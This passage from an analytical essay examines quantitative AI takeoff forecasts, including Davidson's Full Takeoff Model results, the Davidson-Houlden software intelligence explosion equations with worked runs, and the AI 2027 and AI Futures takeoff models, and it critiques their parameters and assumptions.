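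A modeller could instead trust the evidence about the gap and use it to set a minimum for the training requirements, an alternative Davidson mentions in setting out the best case for a slow takeoff. Someone confident that the gap is at least 5 OOMs would conclude from the weakness of 2022's AI that the 100% AI needs at least 10³² FLOP. They would discard the runs with low requirements, and the remaining takeoffs would be longer. The choice depends on whether the modeller puts more trust in estimates of the gap or of the training requirements, both of which are poorly known. Davidson's evidence doesn't clearly favour the training requirements, since those estimates rest on comparisons with the brain.

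### The results

The table gives the length of takeoff in years for two versions of the simulation. The first uses Davidson's main distribution of training requirements, with a median of about 10³⁶ FLOP. Davidson ran the second, with a median of about 10³¹ FLOP, because some people considered the first median high. "Economy" is Davidson's usual measure, the time from 20% to 100% of all cognitive tasks, and "Research" is the same measure for software and hardware research tasks only.

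| Percentile | Economy, main run | Research, main run | Economy, lower requirements | Research, lower requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| 99% | 28 | 30.7 | 20 | 24.2 |

These results are from 2023 and depend on what Davidson believed then about spending, algorithms and the AI available. They are also the model's raw output, which Davidson adjusted by judgement before stating a forecast. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median date of 2045 for the 100% AI, while Davidson's report gives 2.9 years and 2043. The figures probably differ because they come from different versions of the inputs.

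The median of 2.9 years is well below the five years that the model gives when every input is at its best guess. The middle gap and the middle speed need not produce the median takeoff, although they did in the table of nine takeoffs. In the FTM, two things skew the draws toward shorter takeoffs. The check against the present lowers the median gap to 3.3 OOMs, which by itself brings the median takeoff down to about four years. The rest of the difference comes from how easily AI can automate research. In the best-guess run, research is only slightly easier to automate than the rest of the economy, but the simulation also includes runs where it is much easier. In those runs, AI is already doing most of the research when takeoff begins, which brings the median down to about three years.

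Davidson traces most of the takeoffs under a year to the same possibility, together with small gaps and plenty of room to raise the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run. A small gap is rarely enough by itself. In the best-guess case, spending on the largest run grows by 97% a year at the start of takeoff, and software and chips together improve by 54%. That is 0.66 OOMs a year, so even a gap of 1 OOM takes a year and a half to cross. If AI triples the pace of research, the 54% becomes 162%, the total rises to 1.1 OOMs a year, and crossing the same gap takes just under eleven months. By the formula for the boost from automation, tripling the pace requires AI to do between 31% and 67% of research tasks, depending on how much the tasks left to humans slow research down.

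Lower training requirements shorten takeoff by affecting both the gap and the speed of crossing it. They put a lower ceiling on the gap, and they make takeoff start earlier, when the largest run still uses a tiny share of the world's chips. Davidson estimated that this share could grow by 3 to 4 OOMs from its level at the time, but by only 1 to 2 OOMs from its likely level in 2030. If takeoff starts early, developers can therefore cross a small gap mostly by buying or borrowing existing chips.

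In the rerun, the median takeoff for the economy drops to 1.7 years. The probability of a takeoff in under a year rises from about 15% to about 32%, if we interpolate between the percentiles on a logarithmic scale. The median date for the 100% AI moves from 2043 to 2034. The fast end of the research columns hardly changes, though, and its 10th percentile is slightly longer than before.

### Runs that never finish

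The percentiles exclude the 11% of runs in which full automation did not happen by 2100, so the table describes about 8,900 takeoffs. The median length of 2.9 years therefore assumes a complete takeoff this century. Of the takeoffs in the table, 15% last less than a year, so the simulated probability of such a takeoff before 2100 is 15% times 0.89, or about 13%.

The omission also biases the results toward short takeoffs. A takeoff that begins in 2090 counts only if it ends within ten years, while one that begins in 2030 can last seventy. Statisticians call such observations censored. If every excluded run had a takeoff longer than the median, the true median would be at the 56th percentile of the published distribution, or about 3.5 years. This is an upper estimate, because some of the excluded takeoffs might have been short but started late.

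The median dates also need care, because the gap between them is not the median takeoff length. The median year is 2038.3 for the 20% AI and 2043.3 for the 100% AI, five years apart, but the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years. This is partly because the dates cover all 10,000 runs and the durations do not. But even within a single set of runs, the difference between two medians is generally not the median of the differences, since the run with the middle start date may not have the middle end date.

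### The same runs on different clocks

Davidson recorded several other intervals in each run, since takeoff has no obvious start or end. One runs from AI that doubles cognitive output, a measure based on the pace of research progress, to AI that multiplies it by ten. Another runs from world economic growth of 5% a year to 20%. *Takeoff speeds report* uses 5% because it is well above the recent rate of 3%, and 20% because people would probably struggle to keep up with change that fast.

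| Interval, main run | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Probability of under a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive output, from 2 to 10 times | 0.7 | 2.1 | 8.6 | about 20% |
| World economic growth, from 5% to 20% a year | 0.7 | 2.4 | 12.2 | about 20% |
| All cognitive tasks, from 20% to 100% | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 | about 15% |
| Research tasks, from 20% to 100% | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 | about 3% |

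The probabilities in the last column are again interpolations. All four rows come from the same simulation, with the same equations and inputs, but the probability of a "fast takeoff" varies from 3% to 20%. That range is wider than the shift caused by replacing the main training requirements with the lower ones.

The research interval is the longest because it starts earlier. When AI can do 20% of research tasks, people are still doing most of the research, so progress is slow at first. By the time AI can do 20% of tasks in the whole economy, it has often automated most research tasks and progress has already sped up. In the median dates, the research interval starts 1.6 years before the economy-wide one but ends only 0.4 years before it. A policymaker who wants to know how much warning there will be might therefore prefer the research interval, provided that someone outside the AI companies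 can see when it starts.

Davidson acknowledges that the figures in the economic growth row are too high, because AI in the model is put to work as soon as it is capable.

Another way to avoid choosing a starting point is to count back from when AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, do this in response to the objection that 20% is arbitrary. They give each quantity's median doubling time, in years, at several points before that date.

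| Quantity | 10 years before | 5 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Software | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| World output | 21.1 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

Between ten and five years before the end, software progress barely speeds up. Its doubling time then halves over the next three years and falls to about ten weeks in the year after that. Most of the acceleration comes late, whichever starting point one picks. The rows don't describe a single simulated future, because each figure is the median for that quantity alone, and the run with the median software figure may have a very different figure for chips.

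### A "slow takeoff" of three years

The published output of the main simulation also lists a 74% probability of "slow takeoff" without defining the term. This probability seems hard to reconcile with a median of 2.9 years. The term most likely refers to a test that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed, which *Takeoff speeds report* quotes in its discussion of economic measures. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

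A takeoff that looks abrupt by other standards can count as slow on Christiano's test. Suppose that world output grows by 8%, 12%, 22% and 40% in four successive years, and then by 100% in the fifth. Output grows by a factor of 2.07 over the first four years, so this takeoff is slow, even though annual growth rose from 8% to 100% in four years. The test also doesn't use the 20% threshold. The four-year doubling may begin well before AI can do a fifth of all tasks, so a takeoff that lasts three years on Davidson's main measure can still be slow on Christiano's.

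Older definitions would label these takeoffs differently. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists Christiano's test alongside the definitions in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. By those durations, most of Davidson's simulated takeoffs are moderate, and none of the published percentiles is fast. However, Bostrom was timing a different period, from human-level AI to superintelligence.

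Christiano's test comes from a more general method of comparing each doubling time of world output with the next. If output doubles in eight years and then in two, the ratio is 4. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow, and expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 during the transition to advanced AI. The four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between about 2 and 3, and every doubling since then has had a ratio below 2. This measure needs no arbitrary start or end, and it can be compared with the historical record. But output may lag far behind what AI can do, so the ratios could stay low until very late.

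### Which inputs matter most

Sixteen main parameters are too many to research equally well, so Davidson wanted to know which of them have the greatest effect on takeoff. The method was to set one parameter to its conservative value and then to its aggressive value, keep all the others at their best guesses, and note how much the length of takeoff changed. Open Philanthropy's report ranks seven, starting with the most important:

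1. The compute needed to train the 100% AI.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel, which determines how much faster progress gets when research effort doubles.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier research is to automate than the rest of the economy.
6. How much the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research.
7. How far developers can lower the training requirements by letting AI think for longer.

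The last of these matters because developers can often get better answers from an AI by running it for longer instead of training a larger one. In one OpenAI experiment, generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. An AI trained with too little compute to replace all human workers might therefore still replace them if there were enough computers to run it. The reviewer of Davidson's draft complained in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that the model had this trade-off switched off, even though its results were very sensitive to it and developers would surely use it.

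A parameter can rank high because the equations respond strongly to it, or because Davidson was very unsure of its value and gave it a wide range. The difference hardly matters for deciding what to research next, since narrowing the range would help in both cases. But someone with different ranges would get a different order, so the ranking does not measure how strongly each parameter affects the outcome.

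Epoch AI calls the analysis "superficial", and the reviewer notes that it can mislead because it tests each parameter at only one setting of the others, when the parameter's effect may depend on that setting. In the nine takeoffs, for example, the gap and the speed seem equally important when the other is held at its middle value. Moving the gap from 8 OOMs to 1 shortens takeoff by 5.4 years, and moving the speed from 0.5 to 2 OOMs a year shortens it by 5.25 years. Averaged over all three values of the other input, the effects are 7.6 years for the gap and 6.25 for the speed. The reviewer suggested calculating such averages, along with the effects of changing parameters in pairs and the correlation of each parameter with takeoff length across all the Monte Carlo runs.

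None of the investment growth rates ranks in the top seven, although rising spending accounts for most of the speed at the start of takeoff. The ranking method changes one rate at a time and holds the others fixed. In the Monte Carlo runs, these rates are strongly correlated, so their joint effect may be much larger than the ranking suggests.

The ranking is also in years, which is not the best unit for someone worried about very fast takeoffs. At 1.3 OOMs a year, reducing the gap from 8 OOMs to 4 shortens takeoff by about three years, from six years to three. Reducing it from 2 OOMs to 1 shortens takeoff by only nine months, from eighteen months to nine.

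## A small model worked through: AI improving its own software

Unlike the Full Takeoff Model, the model that Davidson and Tom Houlden built for *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* is small enough for a person to follow a run by hand. It includes only the loop in which AI improves AI software, and leaves out chip design, investment and the wider economy. The core of the simulation is four lines of code with four uncertain inputs.

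A run begins when an AI company first deploys AI that can do all of its AI research. Davidson and Houlden define this as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour as before. The company's computing power then stays constant, and nobody pauses the work to check that the new systems are safe. "Software" covers every source of progress other than computing power, including algorithms, training data and ways of getting more out of a finished model.

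The model's output is the amount of AI progress made in a year, rather than a takeoff time. The unit is one year of progress at the 2020 to 2024 pace. Three of these units separate GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separate ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

### The equations

Let $S$ be the level of software, $L$ the cognitive labour that goes into improving it, and $C$ the computing power available for experiments. Then

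$$\dot S = a\,R^{\lambda} S^{1-\beta}, \qquad R = (bL)^{\alpha}(cC)^{1-\alpha}, \qquad L = dS$$

The first equation gives the speed at which software improves, $\dot S$, from the amount of research $R$. The exponent $\lambda$, which is below 1, accounts for duplicated effort, and $\beta$ accounts for improvements getting harder to find. In the second equation, $\alpha$ is the importance of labour relative to experiments. This equation lets extra labour partly make up for a shortage of computing power, an assumption critics dispute. The third equation completes the feedback loop, since better software means more AI labour. The constants $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ only set the starting speed.

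With $C$ fixed, $R$ is proportional to $S^{\alpha}$. Putting that into the first equation and dividing by $S$ gives a growth rate proportional to $S^{\lambda\alpha-\beta}$. Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda\alpha-\beta}$, and multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by $2^{\beta-\lambda\alpha}$. Davidson and Houlden rewrite the exponent with two quantities that are easier to estimate, $p = \lambda\alpha$ and $r = \lambda\alpha/\beta$:

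$$\text{next doubling time} = \text{last doubling time} \times 2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

$p$ is how many times the pace of progress doubles if the amount of parallel labour suddenly doubles. As before, $r$ is how many times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. If $r$ is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling is quicker than the last, while if $r$ is below 1, each takes longer. The value of $p$ determines how sharp the acceleration or slowdown is, but not which of them occurs.

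The human population once grew in the same way. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that the population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people produced more food and more ideas about how to produce it, so doubling the number of people more than doubled output.

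### Three runs by hand

Davidson and Houlden assume that software had recently been doubling every three months. At their median estimate, automating research makes progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes 3/8 of a month, or about 11 days. The table shows what happens next if software has no upper limit, for the median values of $r$ and $p$ and for two extreme pairs from the ranges the simulation draws from.

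| | Median run | Fast run | Slow run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| $p$ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Each doubling time, relative to the last | 0.97 | 0.74 | 1.17 |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 3.2 months | 1.4 months | 8.3 months |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 8 days | 18 hours | 46 days |

In the fast run, the doubling times form a geometric series, and their sum is finite:

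$$\frac{0.375}{1-0.74} \approx 1.4 \text{ months}$$

Software becomes infinitely good in about six weeks, which is impossible. The median run has the same problem, but it is harder to see because a ratio of 0.97 looks almost like steady growth. Each doubling takes 3% less time than the one before, so the doubling time roughly halves every 20 doublings. The first 20 doublings take 5.5 months, the next 20 take 2.75, and the next 20 take about 1.4, so even infinitely many would take no more than 11 months.

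The slow run loses speed instead. Software doubles about 12 times in the first year, compared with 32 times at a constant pace. After 13 doublings, about fifteen months in, it is back to doubling every three months, as it did when people did the research.

To prevent infinite progress, the model sets a ceiling on software and lowers $r$ by the same amount at each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. If $r_0$ is the starting value and $N$ the number of doublings from start to ceiling, then

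$$r_{i+1} = r_i - \frac{r_0}{N}$$

Acceleration stops when $r$ falls to 1, well before software reaches the ceiling. This happens about 17% of the way to the ceiling if $r$ starts at 1.2, and about 72% of the way if it starts at 3.6.

To see how the ceiling affects the median run, we convert doublings into years of progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounted for half of recent AI progress and computing power for the other half. Software doubled four times a year, so a year of total progress equals eight doublings of software. Three years of progress is 24 doublings and ten years is 80. The median distance to the ceiling is 11 years, or 88 doublings.

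With that ceiling, the median run speeds up by about 30%, peaking after about 15 doublings, then falls below its starting speed before it is a third of the way to the limit. I calculate from the four lines of code that it completes about 35 doublings in its first year, or between four and five years of progress.

At a constant eight times the old pace, it would have made 32 doublings, or exactly four years. So in the median run, nearly all of the gain comes from the initial speed-up and very little from the feedback loop.

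Anyone rebuilding the model should check the conversion from years to doublings against the code. A footnote in the paper uses four doublings a year, which would put even the most distant ceiling, 16 years, only 64 doublings away. No run could then exceed eight years of total progress, yet 18% of the published runs pass ten. A rate of eight doublings a year fits the results.

### Where the ranges come from

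The simulation draws the distance to the ceiling from a uniform distribution and the other three inputs from log-uniform ones.

| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, $r$ | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour, $p$ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

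The three-month doubling time that all runs share is an estimate. Forethought, the research group that published the model, had earlier estimated in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the efficiency of training and running AI doubles every six months. That was a compromise between about eight months, which ignores improvements made after the main training run, and about four months, which includes cheaper hardware. Davidson and Houlden halved the six-month figure because a developer can use more efficient training to build a more capable AI, which is worth more than extra copies of the old one.

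Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 for the initial speed-up, lower than all the estimates they had, because weaker AI will already have made the easiest improvements by the time research is fully automated. Five AI researchers, asked directly, gave answers that imply software progress about 10 times as fast. When the same five were asked about each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied a factor of 28. A calculation based on interviews for *AI 2027* gives 21. The model's own equations give 15. At the median values, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by $30^{0.3}$, or 2.8 times, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies that by $30^{0.5}$, or 5.5.

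The distance to the ceiling is the least certain input. A human brain uses roughly 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years of learning. If the first AI that can do all AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, it learns 4 OOMs less efficiently than a person, and Davidson and Houlden allow for 2 to 6. They then list ways to learn more efficiently than people do. The brain may see far too little data for its size, and correcting that could improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints 3 to 100. Multiplying all the gains on their list gives 4 to 14 OOMs, and they lower the top to 10 in case some of the gains overlap. Adding the two ranges gives 6 to 16 OOMs, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace of one OOM a year.

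In the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one reader asked why a better learning algorithm should be worth 3 to 30 times and not 3 million. Davidson replied that this estimate was "especially ungrounded", that the numbers were guesses by people with relevant expertise, and that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation's range. The estimate of $p$ is also poorly supported. It is the product of 0.6 for duplicated effort, for which the authors knew of no good evidence, and an assumed 0.5 for labour's share of software progress.

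### How r went from 1.4 to 1.2

There is more evidence about $r$, because researchers can compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people improving it has grown. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's study of image recognition, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of the researcher population. They then make five adjustments to that figure.

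| Adjustment | Reason | $r$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 2 | More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | The data leave out improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Reduce by a quarter | Computing power for experiments will no longer grow | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers will no longer get new, larger hardware to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
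| Subtract 0.5 | The easiest improvements will be gone by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The fraction 9/16 is Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time for efficiency in image recognition divided by the 16-month doubling time behind the Full Takeoff Model's software estimate. The 16-month figure is for a fixed level of performance, which removes most of the benefit of larger hardware. The last adjustment applies the ceiling rule in advance to the roughly three OOMs of progress expected by 2030. If software is 10 OOMs from its limit and $r$ is 1.7, each OOM lowers $r$ by 0.17.

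The final figure is close to the Full Takeoff Model's 1.25, but that isn't independent confirmation, since both estimates apply large corrections to data on image recognition. The two models also measure software in different units.

The adjustments are so large that a modest change to one of them can determine whether progress accelerates. The factor of 2 for capability is a compromise between an estimate of 1.7 from small machine learning experiments and one of 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If the other steps are unchanged, a factor of 1.7 gives a median $r$ of 1.02, and a factor of 2.5 gives 1.5. If the range still extends a factor of three either side of the median, the probability that $r$ is above 1 is 51% with the lower factor, 58% at the published median, and 68% with the higher factor.

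That factor also depends on treating a smarter AI as equal to a larger number of ordinary ones. A commenter objected that a superhuman researcher might make discoveries that no number of human-level researchers could. Davidson answered that the model compares only small steps in ability. It estimates how many average researchers would equal one slightly better one, then assumes that each further step speeds up research by the same factor. Nobody has data on whether this holds beyond the human range.

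To check the result without this conversion, Davidson and Houlden also estimated $r$ from efficiency alone and got between 1 and 2. Epoch AI's figures for other kinds of software vary more widely: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.6 for programs that test whether logical formulas can be true, and 3.5 for general problem solvers.

More recent work hasn't settled whether $r$ is above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite a study by Ho and Whitfill with central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. They calculate that if $r$ stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* accepts that much of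 the probability in such estimates lies above 1. But it argues that the data are weak and the models misspecified, and that targeted experiments would be more useful.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits $r$ into returns to efficiency and returns to capability. Efficiency is how much research AI gets out of each unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1, because fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other. The central estimate for capability is 3.45, well above 1. For efficiency it is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerates in 49% of the simulated draws.

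If Tadepalli is right, Davidson and Houlden's first adjustment is the doubtful one, because it lets gains in capability compensate for weak gains in efficiency. The most useful thing to measure would then be how fast efficiency is improving, since existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, while knowing all the other inputs together would resolve only 24%.

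### The results and what drives them

| Progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously, and give the one-year results as about 60% and 20%. The count uses the fastest year in each run, so a run that starts slowly but has a high $r$ may take a few years to reach its top speed and still count.

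Davidson estimated that *AI 2027*'s median scenario has about six years of progress in the eight months after its superhuman coder arrives. The model gives very roughly a 20% chance of faster progress than that. It leaves out growth in computing power, which Davidson estimated would add half a year to a year of progress to the fastest year.

A reader can nearly reproduce the one-year column without any feedback at all. If software progressed at a constant speed, three years of total progress in one year would take a speed-up of 6, because software has to do the work of computing power as well. Ten years would take a speed-up of 20. In a log-uniform distribution from 2 to 32, the probabilities of exceeding those values are

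$$\frac{\ln(32/6)}{\ln(32/2)} \approx 60\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\ln(32/20)}{\ln(32/2)} \approx 17\%$$

The published figures are 57% and 18%, but the match is partly a coincidence. Feedback pushes some runs above the three-year mark and others below it, in nearly equal numbers because the median $r$ is close to 1. The ten-year calculation ignores the ceiling, which is less than ten years away in 40% of runs. Allowing for the ceiling would cut the calculated 17% to 10%, so feedback has to account for the rest of the published 18%.

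The four-month column shows the effect of feedback more clearly. If the speed-up stayed constant, three years of progress in four months would require a speed-up of 18, which has a probability of 21%, about half the published 41%. Ten years of progress would require a speed-up of 60, far above the maximum of 32, so its probability would be zero instead of 12%.

Lukas Finnveden tested the ten-year result by changing one assumption at a time in the online version of the model, and reported what he found in the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. With no ceiling, about 60% of runs achieved ten years of progress in one year. This is roughly the probability that $r$ starts above 1, since such runs eventually pass any target. With the ceiling restored and $r$ set to 3.6, about 60% of runs again achieved it, which is roughly the probability that the ceiling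 is more than ten years away. When Finnveden drew $r$ from its usual range but kept it constant until software hit the ceiling, the result was 33%, close to the product of the two probabilities, 36%.

The drop from 33% to 18% therefore comes from the rule that $r$ declines steadily on the way to the ceiling. No data support this rule, and Davidson and Houlden say it could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might stay high until software is within an OOM of its limits, which would favour the higher figure. Davidson leans towards a faster decline, because even an $r$ that starts at 4 could plausibly fall below 1 after a few OOMs, whereas in the model it stays above 1 for three-quarters of the way to the ceiling.

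The three-year result is much less sensitive to all this. Finnveden found that the ceiling lowers it by only 5 to 10 percentage points, because even the nearest ceiling is six years away.

Finnveden also questioned the height of the ceiling, and Davidson reran the model after raising the top of the range for improvements beyond human learning from 10 OOMs to 16. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage points, and the chance of more than 15 years in four months went from almost nothing to about 10%. 16 OOMs seemed too high to Davidson, but he called it a reasonable choice. For someone worried about the most extreme outcomes, the guesses about the ceiling matter at least as much as the better-studied $r$.

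### Drawing r and p separately

The simulation draws $r$ and $p$ independently, although both contain $\lambda\alpha$. It could instead draw $\lambda\alpha$ and $\beta$ and calculate $r$ from them. With $\beta$ at 0.25, a $p$ of 0.15 would then imply an $r$ of 0.6, and a $p$ of 0.6 would imply an $r$ of 2.4.

Davidson and Houlden raise this objection and reply that the evidence is about $r$, not $\beta$. Suppose the historical record shows that $r$ is 2. Then $\beta$ must be 0.15 if $p$ is 0.3, and 0.3 if $p$ is 0.6. Learning that $p$ is high should therefore raise the estimate of $\beta$ and leave the estimate of $r$ unchanged.

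The reply works for the historical estimate of 1.4, but less well for the adjusted one. Davidson and Houlden lowered $r$ by a quarter because computing power for experiments will stop growing. The size of that reduction depends on $\alpha$, which measures the relative importance of experiments and labour, and $p$ also depends on $\alpha$. If labour matters less than they assume, $r$ and $p$ should both be lower.

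The initial speed-up should also be lower, because the formula that gave 15 with $\alpha$ at 0.5 gives about 5 with $\alpha$ at 0.3. Linking the three inputs would produce more runs that start fast and accelerate sharply, and more that start slowly and stay slow. The authors doubt that a more sophisticated procedure would change the results much, given how little anyone knows about the inputs.

### Retraining and a gradual start

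In the basic model, software improves continuously, but developers have to train new AI systems to benefit from many of the improvements. One variant of the model assumes that whenever the pace of progress doubles, the time spent on training must halve, and that this uses up one doubling of software. If the pace would have doubled after five doublings, it now doubles after six. Writing $x$ for the old exponent $p(1/r-1)$, the new one is

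$$\frac{x}{1+|x|}$$

With retraining included and no ceiling, the fast run takes 2.0 months to reach infinity instead of 1.4. In the slow run, each doubling takes 1.14 times as long as the last instead of 1.17, because developers can let training take longer as progress slows. Across the simulation, these effects roughly cancel. The chance of three years of progress in one year is 57% with retraining and 56% without, and the chance of ten years is 19% with retraining and 17% without.

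This is less reassuring than it looks, because the variant assumes developers can shorten training as much as they need to. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more, and they found no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow progress. The whole fast run would be over before one such training run finished.

The other variant begins before AI can do all of the research. At first, AI adds 10% to the pace of software progress. Its contribution grows to the full speed-up over five years, while computing power doubles 12 times. Because the run starts earlier, Davidson and Houlden remove the discount for easy improvements already made. The median $r$ rises back to 1.7, and the distance to the ceiling becomes 9 to 19 years.

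| Progress achieved | Basic model | Gradual start |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth in one year | 56% | 59% |
| At least 3 years' worth in four months | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years' worth in one year | 17% | 32% |
| At least 10 years' worth in four months | 12% | 24% |

Davidson explained in the comments that a gradual start nearly doubles the chance of ten years' progress in one year because the inputs also changed. With the old inputs, a gradual start makes takeoff slower, as expected, since weaker AI has more time to use up the easy improvements. With the new ones, the probability that $r$ starts above 1 rises from 58% to 74%, and the probability that the ceiling is at least ten years away rises from 60% to 90%.

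The two sets of inputs also give slightly different values of $r$ at the moment when AI takes over all the research. The basic model starts at that point, with a median $r$ of 1.2. In the gradual variant, $r$ has only fallen from 1.7 to about 1.3 by then, if software has improved by 3 OOMs and the ceiling is at its median of 14. Davidson thinks the gradual variant is probably the better model, in which case the headline estimate of about a 20% chance of ten years of progress in one year would be too low.

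## Checking how far the equations decide the answer

Drawing parameters at random does not correct a mistake in the equations. The size of such mistakes is hard to judge because forecasters rarely build the same forecast twice. The AI Futures Project is an exception. It published timelines and takeoff models with *AI 2027* in April 2025 and replaced them with the AI Futures Model that December. Eli Lifland supplied parameters for both the old and new models, so comparing their results shows roughly how much of the answer came from the equations.

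### Human time divided by a speed-up

The takeoff model in AI 2027 starts from a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of a company's best programmer 30 times as fast and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human researcher. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which has the same advantages in all of AI research. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is twice as far above the best human researcher as that person is above the company's median researcher. The last is artificial superintelligence.

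For each step, Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would take without AI's help and with a fixed stock of chips. They also estimated how many times faster software research would go with the AI available at the start of the step and with the AI available at the end.

| Step | Human-only time | Speed-up, start to end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years |
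| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The last column comes from a short calculation. The speed-up rises exponentially from $m_0$ to $m_1$ as the work proceeds, so a step that would take people $H$ years takes

$$T = H\int_0^1 \frac{dp}{m_0\,(m_1/m_0)^p} = H\,\frac{1/m_0 - 1/m_1}{\ln(m_1/m_0)}$$

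This reproduces the published medians for the second and third steps. For the first step, the simulation gives 0.3 years, because in 15% of runs the superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, so that step takes no time. Work that would take people 118 years therefore takes about ten months.

The human-only times have very wide distributions. The 80% range for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The speed-ups, however, are the same in every run, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list as a limitation. The spread of the simulated results therefore doesn't reflect uncertainty about the speed-ups. They had three estimates of the speed-up from a superhuman researcher. Adjusting a survey of five AI researchers gave 24, building up a hypothetical case from survey answers gave 26, and multiplying separate sources of speed-up gave 417. They set the last one aside because it felt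 too high, and used 25. Since $T$ is inversely proportional to the speed-ups, halving all four would double the typical takeoff to about 20 months.

### Coding, research taste and experiments

The AI Futures Model simulates the research process itself. AI first automates coding, which lets a company carry out its experiments faster. It then improves at what the AI Futures Project calls research taste: choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In simplified form,

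$$X = \left(a\,C^{\rho} + (1-a)\,L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \dot S = T\,X\,S^{1-\beta}$$

$L$ is coding labour, $C$ is the computing power available for experiments, and $X$ is the rate at which the company runs experiments. $T$ is now research taste, $S$ is software efficiency, and $\beta$ again measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Better software and bigger training runs raise effective compute, which lets AI do more of the coding and improves its research taste. Unlike the April model, this one lets the company's computing power grow during takeoff.

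Coding labour shares a bracket with experiment compute in the equation, so when computing power is scarce, more coding soon stops helping. Taste, $T$, has no such limit because it multiplies the whole result. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already used this reasoning in April to answer an objection based on Amdahl's law, the rule that the slowest part of a process limits how much the whole can speed up. They argued that an AI that picks experiments twice as valuable doubles progress, even if each experiment takes as long as before. That is plausible for small gains in taste, but the equation extends it to AI far beyond any human researcher, where nobody has data.

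Even within the human range, the evidence is thin. The median estimate from eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind was that research would go 6.25 times as fast if everyone were as good as the company's best person instead of its median one. Taste alone accounted for a factor of 3.25. The April forecast also cited salary differences as evidence of large differences in ability, but Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) argues that a slightly better researcher is worth far more money when a company can run only a few large experiments and a billion people use the product. A hundredfold gap in pay could therefore reflect a much smaller gap in ability.

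### From shrinking doublings to growing ones

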